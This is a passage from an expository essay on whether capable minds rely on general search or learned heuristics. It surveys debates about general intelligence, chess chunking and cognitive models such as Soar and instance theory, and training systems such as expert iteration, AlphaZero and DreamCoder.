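Wentworth also argues that training will tend to produce general search inside AI systems. Training favours compact solutions because a network has a fixed number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If a solution needs only some of them, the others can take almost any value, so many more settings of the network implement that solution and training is more likely to find one. A network that faces varied problems also needs to be general, and the most compact way to be general is to have a few widely useful parts instead of many narrow ones. A search procedure that accepts any goal is especially compact because it can call itself to solve subproblems, such as planning a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento as part of a route from Los Angeles to Seattle.

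Ivan Vendrov had previously argued that training doesn't favour search of this kind. In a comment on the post, he said the existence of general methods for producing heuristics had moved him substantially towards Wentworth's view. But he rejected the argument from compactness. He thought the standard explanation of why large networks generalise was that training keeps their parameters numerically small, which isn't the same as keeping the solution short to describe. For example, a penalty on the sum of squared parameters would favour a hundred parameters of 0.1 (a sum of 1) over a single parameter of 10 (a sum of 100), though the single parameter takes less space to write down.

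Vendrov also suggested a test. If most of a network's parameters were free to vary, it should be possible to distil GPT-3, meaning to train a smaller network to reproduce its results, using 10 to 100 times fewer parameters. He estimated that in practice performance dropped sharply beyond about a twofold reduction, a rough figure from 2022 for which he gave no source. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the parameters free would already be a large advantage. He added that the freedom may lie in combinations of parameters. If changing two parameters together leaves the result the same, there is one free direction, but deleting either one may still do damage. Bushnaq also had some indication, from unpublished mathematics, that small parameters and short descriptions may roughly coincide, and Vendrov agreed that this would matter to his objection.

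The compactness step remains unproven after this exchange. Vendrov also argued that a self-calling search has an advantage only in networks that can feed results back into themselves, which a transformer can't do in a single forward pass. A language model that writes a chain of thought is less restricted, because each step becomes part of the input for the next.

Thane Ruthenis argued for expecting generality without relying on compactness. Agents often meet situations they can't have memorised a response to, and if failure is fatal, only those that can work out a new response survive. Wentworth accepted this as an important point he had missed. A general ability would be useful in such situations, but a large enough stock of flexible heuristics might also meet the need.

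### Rival accounts of general intelligence

Relaxation and training are compatible with different views of what a capable mind contains. These range from the *compact hypothesis*, that one kind of algorithm efficiently handles most real problems, to the *ensemble hypothesis*, that a capable mind combines many narrow methods.

A third, intermediate possibility is that a mind might have a general way of learning narrow methods, without either a universal method for solving problems or a fixed collection of specialised ones. One commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes something similar, a "skill acquisition module" that isn't intelligent by itself but produces specialised modules for each field. Supporters of the ensemble hypothesis sometimes include this possibility, since they may imagine the mind generating narrow methods as it needs them. The distinction still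 matters, because a person with a fixed collection can't learn a task that is too different from all the methods in it, while a person with a general way of learning can, perhaps slowly.

Ruthenis defends a fourth position, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. By general intelligence he means the ability to form new concepts of any kind and make plans with them straight away. He compares it to *Turing-completeness*, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A programming language either has this property or doesn't, and even very simple languages can have it.

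Ruthenis gives the example of a person who has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules again and has an hour to prepare for a match against a machine that moves at random. The person would win easily. They might practise in their head, but Ruthenis thinks they would first see from the rules that the centre square is valuable. He takes this as a sign that people have a general ability to derive heuristics from a description, without trial and error, and he believes animals lack this ability.

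The four positions lead to different expectations about practice, growth and injury.

| Position | Does improvement transfer? | Is there a threshold? | What would damage do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compact algorithm | A better algorithm helps in every field | Possibly, when the algorithm first appears | Harm to the algorithm lowers performance everywhere |
| Ensemble of narrow methods | Only between tasks that share a method | No, abilities accumulate one by one | Particular abilities disappear and others remain |
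| General learner of narrow methods | A new skill helps little elsewhere, but a better learner acquires every skill faster | Possibly, but the benefits arrive slowly | Harm to the learner spares old skills and blocks new ones |
| All-or-nothing general intelligence | Past the threshold, concepts from any field are usable in planning | Yes | Losing the general part leaves only responses to familiar situations |

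These are tendencies, because every position allows for some specialised knowledge. Even with one algorithm for everything, a chess player would have to learn facts about chess that don't help with Go, so poor transfer between the two games is weak evidence against the compact hypothesis. Selective brain damage is more informative. It leaves some people unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise other objects, as we would expect from an ensemble. But in people born blind, the visual part of the brain takes on other work, such as reading braille, which fits a general learner better than a fixed collection.

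The threshold has drawn the most objections. One is that the general part is easy to build and isn't new. Ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and programmers have combined them with planning methods in many ways without any sudden leap in ability. AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable model of its world, is as general as a planner can be, but attempts to approximate it have achieved little. On this view, most of the progress comes from accumulated content, such as good concepts and heuristics. Animals may have much the same algorithm as people and lack only the language and culture that let content build up over generations. Ruthenis replies that language and culture would be useless to a mind that couldn't plan with the new concepts they provide, so they must have developed together with that ability. His critics see little support for this, because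 animals learn flexibly without language.

Others accept that a threshold may exist but expect abilities to rise smoothly on either side of it. One of them compares this to the sum a + ar + ar² + …, which equals a/(1 − r) when r is between 0 and 1. The total is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9. It becomes infinite at the threshold, r = 1, but it is already growing quickly before then.

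Ruthenis concedes that a general component might be weak when it first appears, leaving most decisions to heuristics. Such a system would be hard to tell from one with a very large stock of heuristics and no general component. The concession makes his position more plausible but much harder to test, since neither a smooth rise in ability nor a long period of ordinary performance would count against it.

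### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet calls general intelligence a spectrum and rejects the idea of a threshold above which a system has it. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from those it has met.

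The definition is meant to prevent a system from scoring highly just because it has had a great deal of data or practice. Chollet describes a program that stores a vast number of game situations, each with a good move, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored examples it could play any video game well, but adding more would never make it better at handling something truly different. OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet sees skill as the output of intelligence, much as a written proof is the output of a mathematician's thinking.

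This puts intelligence in the learner and treats the heuristics as what it produces. But Chollet doesn't think the human learner is universal. He compares its ability to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, even in places far from where human bodies evolved, but can't survive on the surface of Venus. People are good at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and effectively unable to do it in four dimensions.

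Chollet proposed a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure this kind of efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. This is more a problem for the benchmark than for the definition, which applies to any range of tasks. The definition is still difficult to use, because someone has to choose the range of tasks and estimate how much each system already knew.

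### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun held that it is specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

LeCun and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but is poor at chess compared with a computer program that isn't especially hard to write. They report Hassabis's view that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They reply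 that people have limited time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". Hassabis uses it for what a brain could do with unlimited resources, and LeCun for what it can do with the resources it has. Someone who carried out universal search with pencil and paper would be general in Hassabis's sense but not in LeCun's, because they could solve almost no real problem with the resources they had. Both could accept that people learn an impressive range of skills, that computers play chess better than people, and that a brain has finite memory. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is a quarrel over semantics. They answer that words matter when they define a field's goal, because calling people general leads researchers to aim at imitating people. That is a reasonable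 argument about which word to use, but it doesn't bear on how minds work.

The paper also makes factual claims, including that true generality isn't feasible, for which the researchers cite the no-free-lunch theorem. That support is weak for the reasons Goldblum and colleagues give, since nobody needs a system that does well on patternless problems. The researchers also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This would follow if the tasks had nothing in common, but if they share structure, effort spent on one also helps with others. A person who learns to read, for example, doesn't have to learn again for each subject. How much structure real tasks share is an empirical question, the same one that divides the compact hypothesis from the ensemble hypothesis.

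A second factual claim is that specialists outperform generalists. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will be worse at proteins than a system built only for proteins. They point to AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction through design and training aimed at that one task. They also cite *negative transfer*, in which training a network on several tasks at once makes it worse at some of them because the tasks compete for its capacity. But they allow an exception for a generalist that develops specialised internal parts, so a single system could match the specialists at both jobs without contradicting the claim. The remaining prediction is that such a system's skill with proteins will depend on parts it doesn't use for laundry.

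They propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* as the goal, meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how quickly the system learns. Despite the paper's title, this describes a general learner that produces specialists, and they acknowledge that Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs. Unlike him, they refuse to call such a learner general and reject human performance as the standard for progress. They also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Speed alone is a less careful measure than Chollet's, because a system with a lot of relevant built-in knowledge can learn a new task quickly without being good at learning.

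## How practice turns search into heuristics in people

A beginner at chess works through what might follow each move, while a master often sees a good move almost at once. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) recounts the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that masters consider about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but better ones. De Groot remarked that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. If he was right, much of a master's skill comes into play before they have searched much. Every master was once a beginner, so this part of the skill must come largely from practice.

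### What chess players see in five seconds

Chase and Simon tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. Some positions came from real games, and the experimenters made others by scattering the pieces from a real position at random. The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly at the first attempt.

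| Position | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game (24–26 pieces) | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| End of a real game (12–15 pieces) | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Middle-game pieces placed at random | about 2 | about 2.5 | about 3 |

Chase and Simon proposed that players remember familiar groups of pieces, called *chunks*, and that a master knows more and larger ones. A row of pawns in front of a castled king might be several facts for a beginner but only one for a master. A better general memory wouldn't explain the master's advantage, because it would have helped him with the random boards too.

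To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they timed how long players paused between placing pieces. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to be related. For example, neighbouring pieces of the same type and colour that didn't defend each other made up 21.6 per cent of these quick pairs but only 1.3 per cent of the pairs separated by a longer pause, which is close to the rate for pieces picked at random. More than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three types: chains of pawns, castled kings, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

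The master recalled both larger chunks and more of them than the beginner. In middle-game positions, his first chunk held 3.8 pieces against the beginner's 2.4, and he recalled 7.7 chunks per position against 5.3. The difference in the number of chunks contradicted the prediction that they would recall equally many, which assumed that everyone's short-term memory holds the same number. Chase and Simon suggest that the master may have organised the chunks into larger structures, or worked out some of the pieces from his knowledge of chess.

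The result for random boards also needed correcting, because stronger players do recall them slightly better. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for at most ten seconds. The strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's own study, which had three players. The advantage is about one extra piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale of chess strength, compared with about five for real positions.

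This correction supports the chunk explanation over the rival view that experts remember a position by understanding it at a higher level. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* gives the example of a player who recognises a particular variation of the Italian opening. A random board has no opening to recognise, but a player who knows tens of thousands of small patterns will occasionally find one there by chance. In Gobet and Simon's computer simulation, recall of random positions likewise rose slowly as the program learned more chunks from real games. They also checked whether stronger players guessed more often, and found that stronger players made no more wrong placements than weaker ones.

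The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. These seem to be very specific, because players recall fewer pieces when shown a mirror image of a real position. This fits the description of heuristics as fast but specialised. Chase and Simon also proposed that familiar patterns bring good moves to mind. De Groot's findings make this plausible, but the recall experiments don't test it directly, because they measure memory for positions and not the choice of moves.

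### Learning from a search

Chess experiments compare people who have already practised with people who haven't, so they don't show how search produces a heuristic. According to Langley (1985), in *Learning to Search*, the learner has to produce some behaviour, work out which parts of it were good or bad, and change its rules accordingly. The second step, *credit assignment*, is the difficult one.

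His example is the Tower of Hanoi with three discs, which has only 27 states. Once a learner has solved it, it can mark every move on the shortest route as good and every move that leads off the route as bad. But this requires a solution, and a large problem may never yield one by general search. Langley therefore lists signs that a learner can use along the way. A move is probably bad if it

- returns to an earlier state
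- reaches a state that a shorter route had already reached
- leads to a dead end
- brings the goal no closer
- breaks a rule of the puzzle.

These signs are general, but a learner can use them to find rules for a specific puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, moving the same disc twice in a row always wastes a move, because the disc could have gone directly to its final peg. A learner could discover this rule while practising with three discs and still apply it when the puzzle has thirty.

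Langley's program, SAGE, learned in this way on six kinds of task. It began with a weak search, created rules for proposing moves, and strengthened those that worked. The rules helped on scaled-up versions of the practice problems, but they carried over to different starting and goal states in only one task. This fits the three-part claim about intelligence and shows that the process can work in a program, but it doesn't show that people learn this way.

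### Soar: storing the answer to an impasse

Allen Newell, who had helped write the General Problem Solver, later designed a program called Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. They intended it partly as a theory of human thought. Soar combines general search and learned rules as follows:

1. Rules propose possible moves and state preferences among them.
2. If the preferences settle the choice, Soar makes the move. If they don't, it has reached an *impasse*.
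3. Soar sets up a subgoal of resolving the impasse. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes this as a new "substate" in working memory, which records why Soar got stuck and is linked to the original problem.
4. Within the subgoal, Soar looks for the missing information, for instance by trying each move in its head and comparing the results.
5. Once it has an answer, it removes the subgoal and stores a new rule. The conditions of the rule are the facts that the answer depended on, and its action is the answer.

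Soar's designers call the last step *chunking* and the new rule a chunk. Unlike a chess chunk, which is a remembered pattern, a Soar chunk is a rule that applies when a pattern is present. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* explains that when a similar situation comes up, the stored rule supplies the result directly, so the impasse never occurs.

In the 8-puzzle, one such rule applies more widely than the case it was learned from. Given only the rules that define the puzzle, Soar searches without much direction until it happens on a solution. Suppose three moves look equally good. Soar tries one, sees that it puts a tile into its correct square, and gives the move a value of 1. A move that takes a tile out of its correct square gets −1, and any other move gets 0. Soar never needed to check the tile's number, so the number doesn't become a condition of the new rule, and the rule applies to every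 tile and every square. But one condition does name the 8-puzzle, so the rule can't be used in any other problem. The rule also has the same weakness as the scoring it came from, which penalises moving a correctly placed tile even though a solver sometimes has to move one out of the way.

In *Towards Chunking as a General Learning Mechanism* (1984), Laird and colleagues tested chunking in Soar on the 8-puzzle, noughts and crosses, and part of a system for configuring computers. Soar improved with practice, and what it learned also helped in new situations. In a separate experiment on computer configuration, the basic version, with 232 rules, took 1,731 decision steps to complete a small task. Adding two rules for choosing between moves reduced this to 243 steps, and adding eight more reduced it to 150. People wrote those ten rules by hand, so this experiment measures how much heuristics help,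 not how well Soar learns them.

If people learn as Soar does, a particular difficulty should disappear suddenly, once they have stored the rule that resolves it. They should work quickly through the parts of an unfamiliar problem where old rules apply, and slow down only where they get stuck. Performance averaged over many difficulties could still improve gradually.

### Instance theory: a race between working it out and remembering

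Gordon Logan proposed a simpler mechanism, *instance theory*, in 1988. In this theory, people begin with a procedure that works for any problem of a given kind, and each time they use it they store that particular problem with its answer rather than forming a general rule. When the problem comes up again, the procedure and the recall of each stored answer start at the same time, and the person gives whichever answer arrives first.

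More memories make an early arrival more likely. Suppose the procedure always takes three seconds and a single memory takes six seconds on average, but with a lot of variation (an exponential distribution). A lone memory will still win the race about 39 per cent of the time. The average response time then falls like this:

| Memories of the problem | Average time to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 seconds |
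| 1 | 2.4 seconds |
| 2 | 1.9 seconds |
| 10 | 0.6 seconds |
| 20 | 0.3 seconds |

The first two memories together save more than a second, while the last ten save only 0.3 seconds. This matches the familiar finding that people improve quickly when they start practising and then more and more slowly. The theory explains this pattern without assuming that the procedure itself gets faster.

Logan tested the idea with alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are correct. Beginners count through the letters, so adding five takes longer than adding two. With enough practice on the same equations, the size of the number makes almost no difference to the time taken, as expected if people remember the answers. Practised people went back to counting when Logan and Stuart Klapp gave them new letters. People who simply memorised a few equations could stop counting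 within a single session, which suggests that the change depends on having the answers in memory rather than on long use of the procedure.

Instance theory thus predicts that practice gives no advantage on an unfamiliar case. This is its clearest difference from Soar, where a rule learned from one tile applies to the other seven. Alphabet arithmetic supports Logan, but the task offers little to generalise about. Working out A + 2 doesn't help with K + 4, whereas positions in a sliding-tile puzzle have much in common. Chess also seems to need something more flexible than whole remembered cases. In a follow-up test, Chase and Simon's master recognised four of nine positions, but he recalled 83 per cent of the pieces in those four, hardly more than the 79 per cent he recalled in the other five.

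### Amortised inference: reusing part of an old answer

Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues have studied *amortised inference*, a mechanism that lies between a general rule and a remembered case. It spreads the work of judging probabilities over many questions by reusing earlier results. Such judgements are often too demanding to work out in full. To work out how likely it is that a patient's cough comes from an infection, for example, a doctor would have to think of every possible cause and weigh them all.

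Suppose a doctor is asked how likely it is that a patient has a cold or flu. The doctor compares each illness with the symptoms and estimates 40 per cent for a cold and 30 per cent for flu, which makes 70 per cent if the patient has only one illness. The doctor is then asked how likely it is that the patient has a cold, flu or bronchitis. The doctor can reuse the 70 per cent and estimate only the chance of bronchitis. If that is 10 per cent, the answer is 80 per cent, and the doctor has assessed one illness instead of three. But any error in the 70 per cent carries over into the new answer.

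Experimenters can use these inherited errors to detect reuse. In a 2018 study, Dasgupta and colleagues asked people two questions in a row about what a natural scene might contain. They knew that people give higher estimates when a question mentions likely objects and lower ones when it mentions unlikely objects. The wording of the first question also affected answers to the second, but only when the two questions were related. A further experiment under mental load suggested that people kept a summary of their earlier answer rather than every possibility they had considered.

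In later work, the researchers extended the idea from reusing one answer to learning to map questions directly to answers. A mind with limited capacity would learn to handle common kinds of question well at the expense of rare ones. Training a neural network to make such estimates is a close parallel. This account differs from both Soar and instance theory in what it predicts for unfamiliar cases. A person will quickly answer a question that resembles familiar ones, even if the resemblance is misleading, and so may be confidently wrong. In instance theory, a person facing a new problem is slow but as accurate as the general procedure allows.

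People probably use more than one of these mechanisms. Someone may remember that 7 × 8 is 56, follow a rule for multiplying by ten, and estimate a restaurant bill from last week's. The predictions are still useful because the time someone takes on a new problem and the mistakes they make can indicate which mechanism they are using.

### When stored rules slow a system down

Storing every useful result might seem harmless, but a system also has to find the right one when it needs it. Steven Minton studied this cost in a planning program in the 1980s, and researchers now call it the *utility problem*. He measured the value of a learned rule as

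utility = (average saving × how often the rule applies) − average cost of checking it

A rule might take four milliseconds to check at every decision and save 200 milliseconds when it applies. If it applies five per cent of the time, it saves an average of six milliseconds per decision (0.05 × 200 − 4). If it applies only one per cent of the time, it adds an average of two milliseconds per decision, even though it is just as correct. Minton's program estimated these quantities and discarded rules that took more time to check than they saved, which worked better than keeping every rule it learned.

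Soar had a related difficulty. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom found that some of its chunks took so much computation to check that learning them made the program slower. If a rule has ten conditions and each could match any of three facts in memory, there may be 3^10 = 59,049 combinations to consider. The number of combinations multiplies with each condition, just as the number of move sequences multiplies with each step of looking ahead. Chunking had replaced a search through moves with a search through memory. They therefore restricted how Soar could describe a situation, so that each condition had only one possible match. This made rules quick to check, but each rule covered fewer situations, so Soar could need more of them.

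Having a large number of rules doesn't necessarily slow a system down. In the 1990s Robert Doorenbos improved the method for matching rules to the situation, and two Soar systems then learned more than 100,000 rules each without slowing down significantly. Human experts also seem to draw on many chunks without slowing down. Chase and Simon let chess players look back at a position while copying it. When players glanced back between placing two pieces, the master took an average of 2.8 seconds between them and the beginner took 3.5. If people checked their chunks one at a time, the master should have been slower, because he had more chunks to check.

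### Changes in the brain with practice

Brain imaging can also help show whether practice replaces one process with another. In a 2005 paper, Jason Chein and Walter Schneider reviewed earlier imaging studies and ran experiments in which people learned to associate pairs of items. They found that a similar set of regions, mainly in the frontal and parietal parts of the brain, was active early in learning for both verbal and non-verbal material, and that this activity fell as people practised. Chein and Schneider describe these regions as a general control network that guides behaviour until the person has learned the task well enough to need less guidance.

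This agrees with the idea that people rely more on general methods at the beginning. The involvement of the same regions with different materials is especially relevant, since wholly separate specialised systems wouldn't obviously need shared regions. But activity might also fall because practised people finish each trial sooner, so that a region does the same work for less time, or because the region works more efficiently. Learning pairs of items also depends mostly on memory, so the regions may be directing attention or holding information in mind rather than trying out possibilities. The results fit both Soar and instance theory, which each predict less deliberate work after practice.

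### Whether two general mechanisms are enough

Some psychologists think their colleagues are too quick to explain behaviour by specialised heuristics. The developers of the PRODIGI model argue that two general mechanisms can explain how people solve many puzzles. People choose the move that seems to make the most progress, and when they run out of such moves, they compare their earlier attempts to discover new kinds of move. The developers tested this account against explanations that relied on knowledge of a particular problem.

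One of the PRODIGI puzzles was the Taxicab problem, in which the player slides cars around a crowded car park to let a taxi out. An earlier researcher had noticed that people leave the taxi where it is until the exit is clear, and suggested that their experience as taxi passengers makes them assume it can't move sooner. The PRODIGI researchers gave the puzzle to 192 students and replaced the taxi and cars with coloured blocks for some of them. This made no detectable difference to how many people solved it or how long they took, which counts strongly against the taxi explanation. Practice on similar puzzles did help, whether or not the practice puzzles mentioned taxis.

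The evidence from the Hobbits and Orcs problem is weaker. The player has to take both groups across a river in a small boat without letting the orcs outnumber the hobbits on either bank. Earlier researchers, including Simon, had proposed that people use a special heuristic, which is to keep the two groups balanced. Among 88 students, 49 per cent began by taking as many creatures across as possible, 30 per cent made a balancing move and 21 per cent did something else. At a later choice the shares were 40, 32 and 28 per cent. The researchers reported both differences as statistically significant, but with 88 people the second split could easily arise by chance if all three moves were equally popular. When they also counted repeated choices, neither difference was significant. Many students also made balancing moves from the start, so the results show at most that progress matters more than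 balance.

In the third experiment, 128 students had to rearrange eight coins so that each touched exactly three others, which requires stacking some of them. A coin tilted on the edge of another was a much better hint than one stacked flat, although both showed that stacking was possible. The researchers concluded that the tilted coin helped mainly by showing people which coin to move first. An earlier team had taken the hint's success as evidence that it freed people from the mistaken assumption that coins must stay flat.

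These experiments give good reason to doubt heuristics that psychologists invented to explain a single puzzle, but less reason to doubt heuristics that people build through practice. The claim for PRODIGI covers only problems that need no knowledge beyond the instructions, and the students worked on each puzzle for only a few minutes, whereas a chess master has practised for years. One of PRODIGI's two mechanisms is also a way of learning from experience, so it could itself produce specialised knowledge.

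The other mechanism depends on the problem more than it appears to, because someone has to decide what counts as progress before the general instruction "make the most progress" can be followed. In the river puzzle, progress is the number of creatures on the far bank, and in the coin puzzle, the number of coins that touch three others. Each count is itself a heuristic, much like the number of misplaced tiles in the 8-puzzle.

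## How training turns search into heuristics in machines

Programs can also turn search into heuristics, and this is easier to study in programs than in people. Researchers can count how much searching a program did, keep a copy from before training, and switch the search off after training to see what the trained part does alone. Board games are the clearest case because their rules define both the possible moves and what counts as success.

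### Training a network to imitate a search

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe a method called *expert iteration*. It uses a slow expert, which searches, and a fast apprentice, which doesn't. The apprentice is a policy, a neural network that looks at a position and proposes a move in a single forward pass. The method repeats four steps:

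1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how strongly it favours each move.
3. The apprentice trains on these records until it can predict them fairly well.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to guide its next searches, which makes the expert stronger too.

They tried it on a 9×9 board of Hex, a game in which each player places stones to build a chain between two opposite sides. Their expert was *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates thousands of games from the current position, trying moves more often if they have done well so far. At the start it needs little more than the rules, because it can finish each simulated game with random moves. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often.

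The apprentice learns more from the number of times the search tried each move than from the search's final choice. If 5,100 of 10,000 simulations began with one move and 4,900 with another, the two moves are probably about equally good, and an apprentice that prefers the second has made only a small mistake. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the chosen moves and another on the proportion of simulations that began with each move. Both failed to predict the expert's move about 47 per cent of the time, but the network trained on proportions was stronger by about 50 Elo points.

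With more training, that network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. A single pass through the network was then about as good as 10,000 simulated games per move.

The researchers then let the network guide the search, and the guided search won 97 per cent of its games against the unguided one. Consulting the network made each simulation take about twice as long. But giving the unguided search twice as many simulations raised its win rate to only 56 per cent, so extra computing time would not have produced the same improvement.

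The cycle can continue as long as the search finds better moves than the network would choose by itself. Once the two agree everywhere, the network has nothing left to learn from the search. In the Hex experiments this point was some way off, and later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts even though the apprentices did no searching. The final expert also won 75.3 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with a hand-made method for ruling out bad moves, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. (A newer MoHex, roughly 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board, was not available for the comparison.)

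### AlphaZero's training loop

Researchers at DeepMind developed the same idea independently for Go, with about 100,000 times as much computation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended it to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program, AlphaZero, has one network with two outputs. One is a policy, **p**, which gives each move a probability. The other is an evaluation function, v, which predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

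AlphaZero begins with random parameters and plays against itself. For every move it runs 800 simulations and records the proportion that went to each option, written **π**. It picks a move at random according to those proportions, and at the end of the game it records the actual result, z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

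The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. The second, summed over all moves a, penalises the network for giving a low probability to moves that the search visited often. The third penalises large parameters, and the constant c sets the strength of that penalty.

Suppose 480 of the 800 simulations went to move A, 240 to B and 80 to C, so **π** is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The network had given these moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and predicted a result of 0.6, and the player won. The first term is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the second is about 1.29. If training moves the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the prediction to 0.9, the terms fall to 0.01 and about 0.90, and the next search starts from these better guesses.

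The result z matters because it comes from the rules of the game. A network trained only on its own searches could learn their mistakes, but a lost game is evidence against an earlier prediction of a win.

AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games on 5,000 specialised processors. It then played 100 games at a minute per move against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Even if the training games averaged only 50 moves, counting both players' moves, training included about 1.8 trillion simulations, at 800 simulations per move. Like the pattern database for the sliding-tile puzzle, the network takes little computation to consult because a very large search was done in advance.

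Silver and colleagues used the same AlphaZero algorithm and most of the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. The chess network can't take a shogi position as input, because it is built for an 8×8 board and shogi uses a 9×9 one. The networks' outputs also differ, with 4,672 encoded moves for chess and 11,259 for shogi. AlphaZero is a good example of a general learner that produces narrow methods, although it is general only across games whose rules it can simulate exactly.

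### DreamCoder: storing reusable pieces of program

AlphaZero's heuristics consist of millions of numbers that are hard to interpret. DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built to write short programs, stores part of what it learns as readable code. It receives a few examples of inputs and outputs, such as unsorted lists beside sorted ones, and looks for a program that turns each input into its output. It learns in three phases:

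- **Wake.** It searches for programs that fit the examples, trying the most probable ones first.
- **Abstraction.** It compares the programs it found and adds the pieces they share to a library. Later programs can use each piece as a single function.
- **Dreaming.** It assembles random programs from the library, turns them into practice problems and solves them. It then trains a network on these solutions, and on earlier real ones, to guess which functions a new problem needs.

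In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder searches for a library that minimises the length of the library plus the length of all its solutions rewritten with that library. A piece of 10 symbols that appears in four solutions takes up 40 symbols, but storing it once and using a one-symbol name in each solution takes only 10 + 4 = 14. A piece that appears only once would take up 11 symbols instead of 10, so it isn't worth storing. Counting the library's length gives DreamCoder some protection against the utility problem, in which a system slows down because it has stored too much.

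Code that programs share can be hard to spot. One early program doubled every number in a list and another subtracted one from every number, but the code they had in common appeared only after DreamCoder rewrote both. It then added *map*, which applies any operation to every item in a list, to its library. Listing the roughly 10^14 ways to rewrite the programs would have taken centuries, so Ellis and colleagues invented a compact way to represent them all, which reduced the work to minutes.

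Sorting a list shows how much the library shortens the search. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, and used that to find the nth largest. A sorting program then only has to call this last function for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The program needed five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. With only the original functions, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

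The formula b^d from lookahead explains most of the difference. Suppose a programmer starts with 20 functions and the library adds another 20. There are 20^32, or about 4 × 10^41, sequences of 32 calls to the original functions, but only 40^5, or about 100 million, sequences of five calls to the larger set. The library doubles the choices at each step but shortens the program enough to make the search feasible. The real search space is larger, presumably because the search must also cover choices of variables and constants. The network makes up for the extra functions by ruling out those that look irrelevant.

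Given ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards. Both kinds of learning contributed. DreamCoder learned to solve nearly all the test problems in drawing pictures and building block towers, while no version that lacked the library or the network solved more than 60 per cent. It also solved more new problems than versions Ellis and colleagues built to store whole solutions instead of shared pieces, much as people store whole answers in instance theory.

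Starting with only arithmetic and a few functions for handling lists, DreamCoder also learned 93 per cent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, and built up operations on vectors along the way. But the researchers chose each set of tasks, and the easy ones supplied pieces for the hard ones. A learner given only hard tasks might never have solved anything to add to its library.

### An earlier form: the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

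The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, the relative of universal search that solved the Tower of Hanoi, depended just as heavily on easier tasks. When Schmidhuber gave it the Tower of Hanoi first, it couldn't get beyond three discs in a week. It succeeded only after he trained it to write a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which a short program can do by calling itself.

The program it found has ten instructions. The first three raise the probability of every instruction in the earlier solution, and the other seven solve the puzzle without using that solution as a component. Schmidhuber estimates that raising those probabilities made the search about a thousand times faster, and that it would otherwise have taken several years. The experience with 1s and 2s therefore worked as a heuristic about what useful programs look like.

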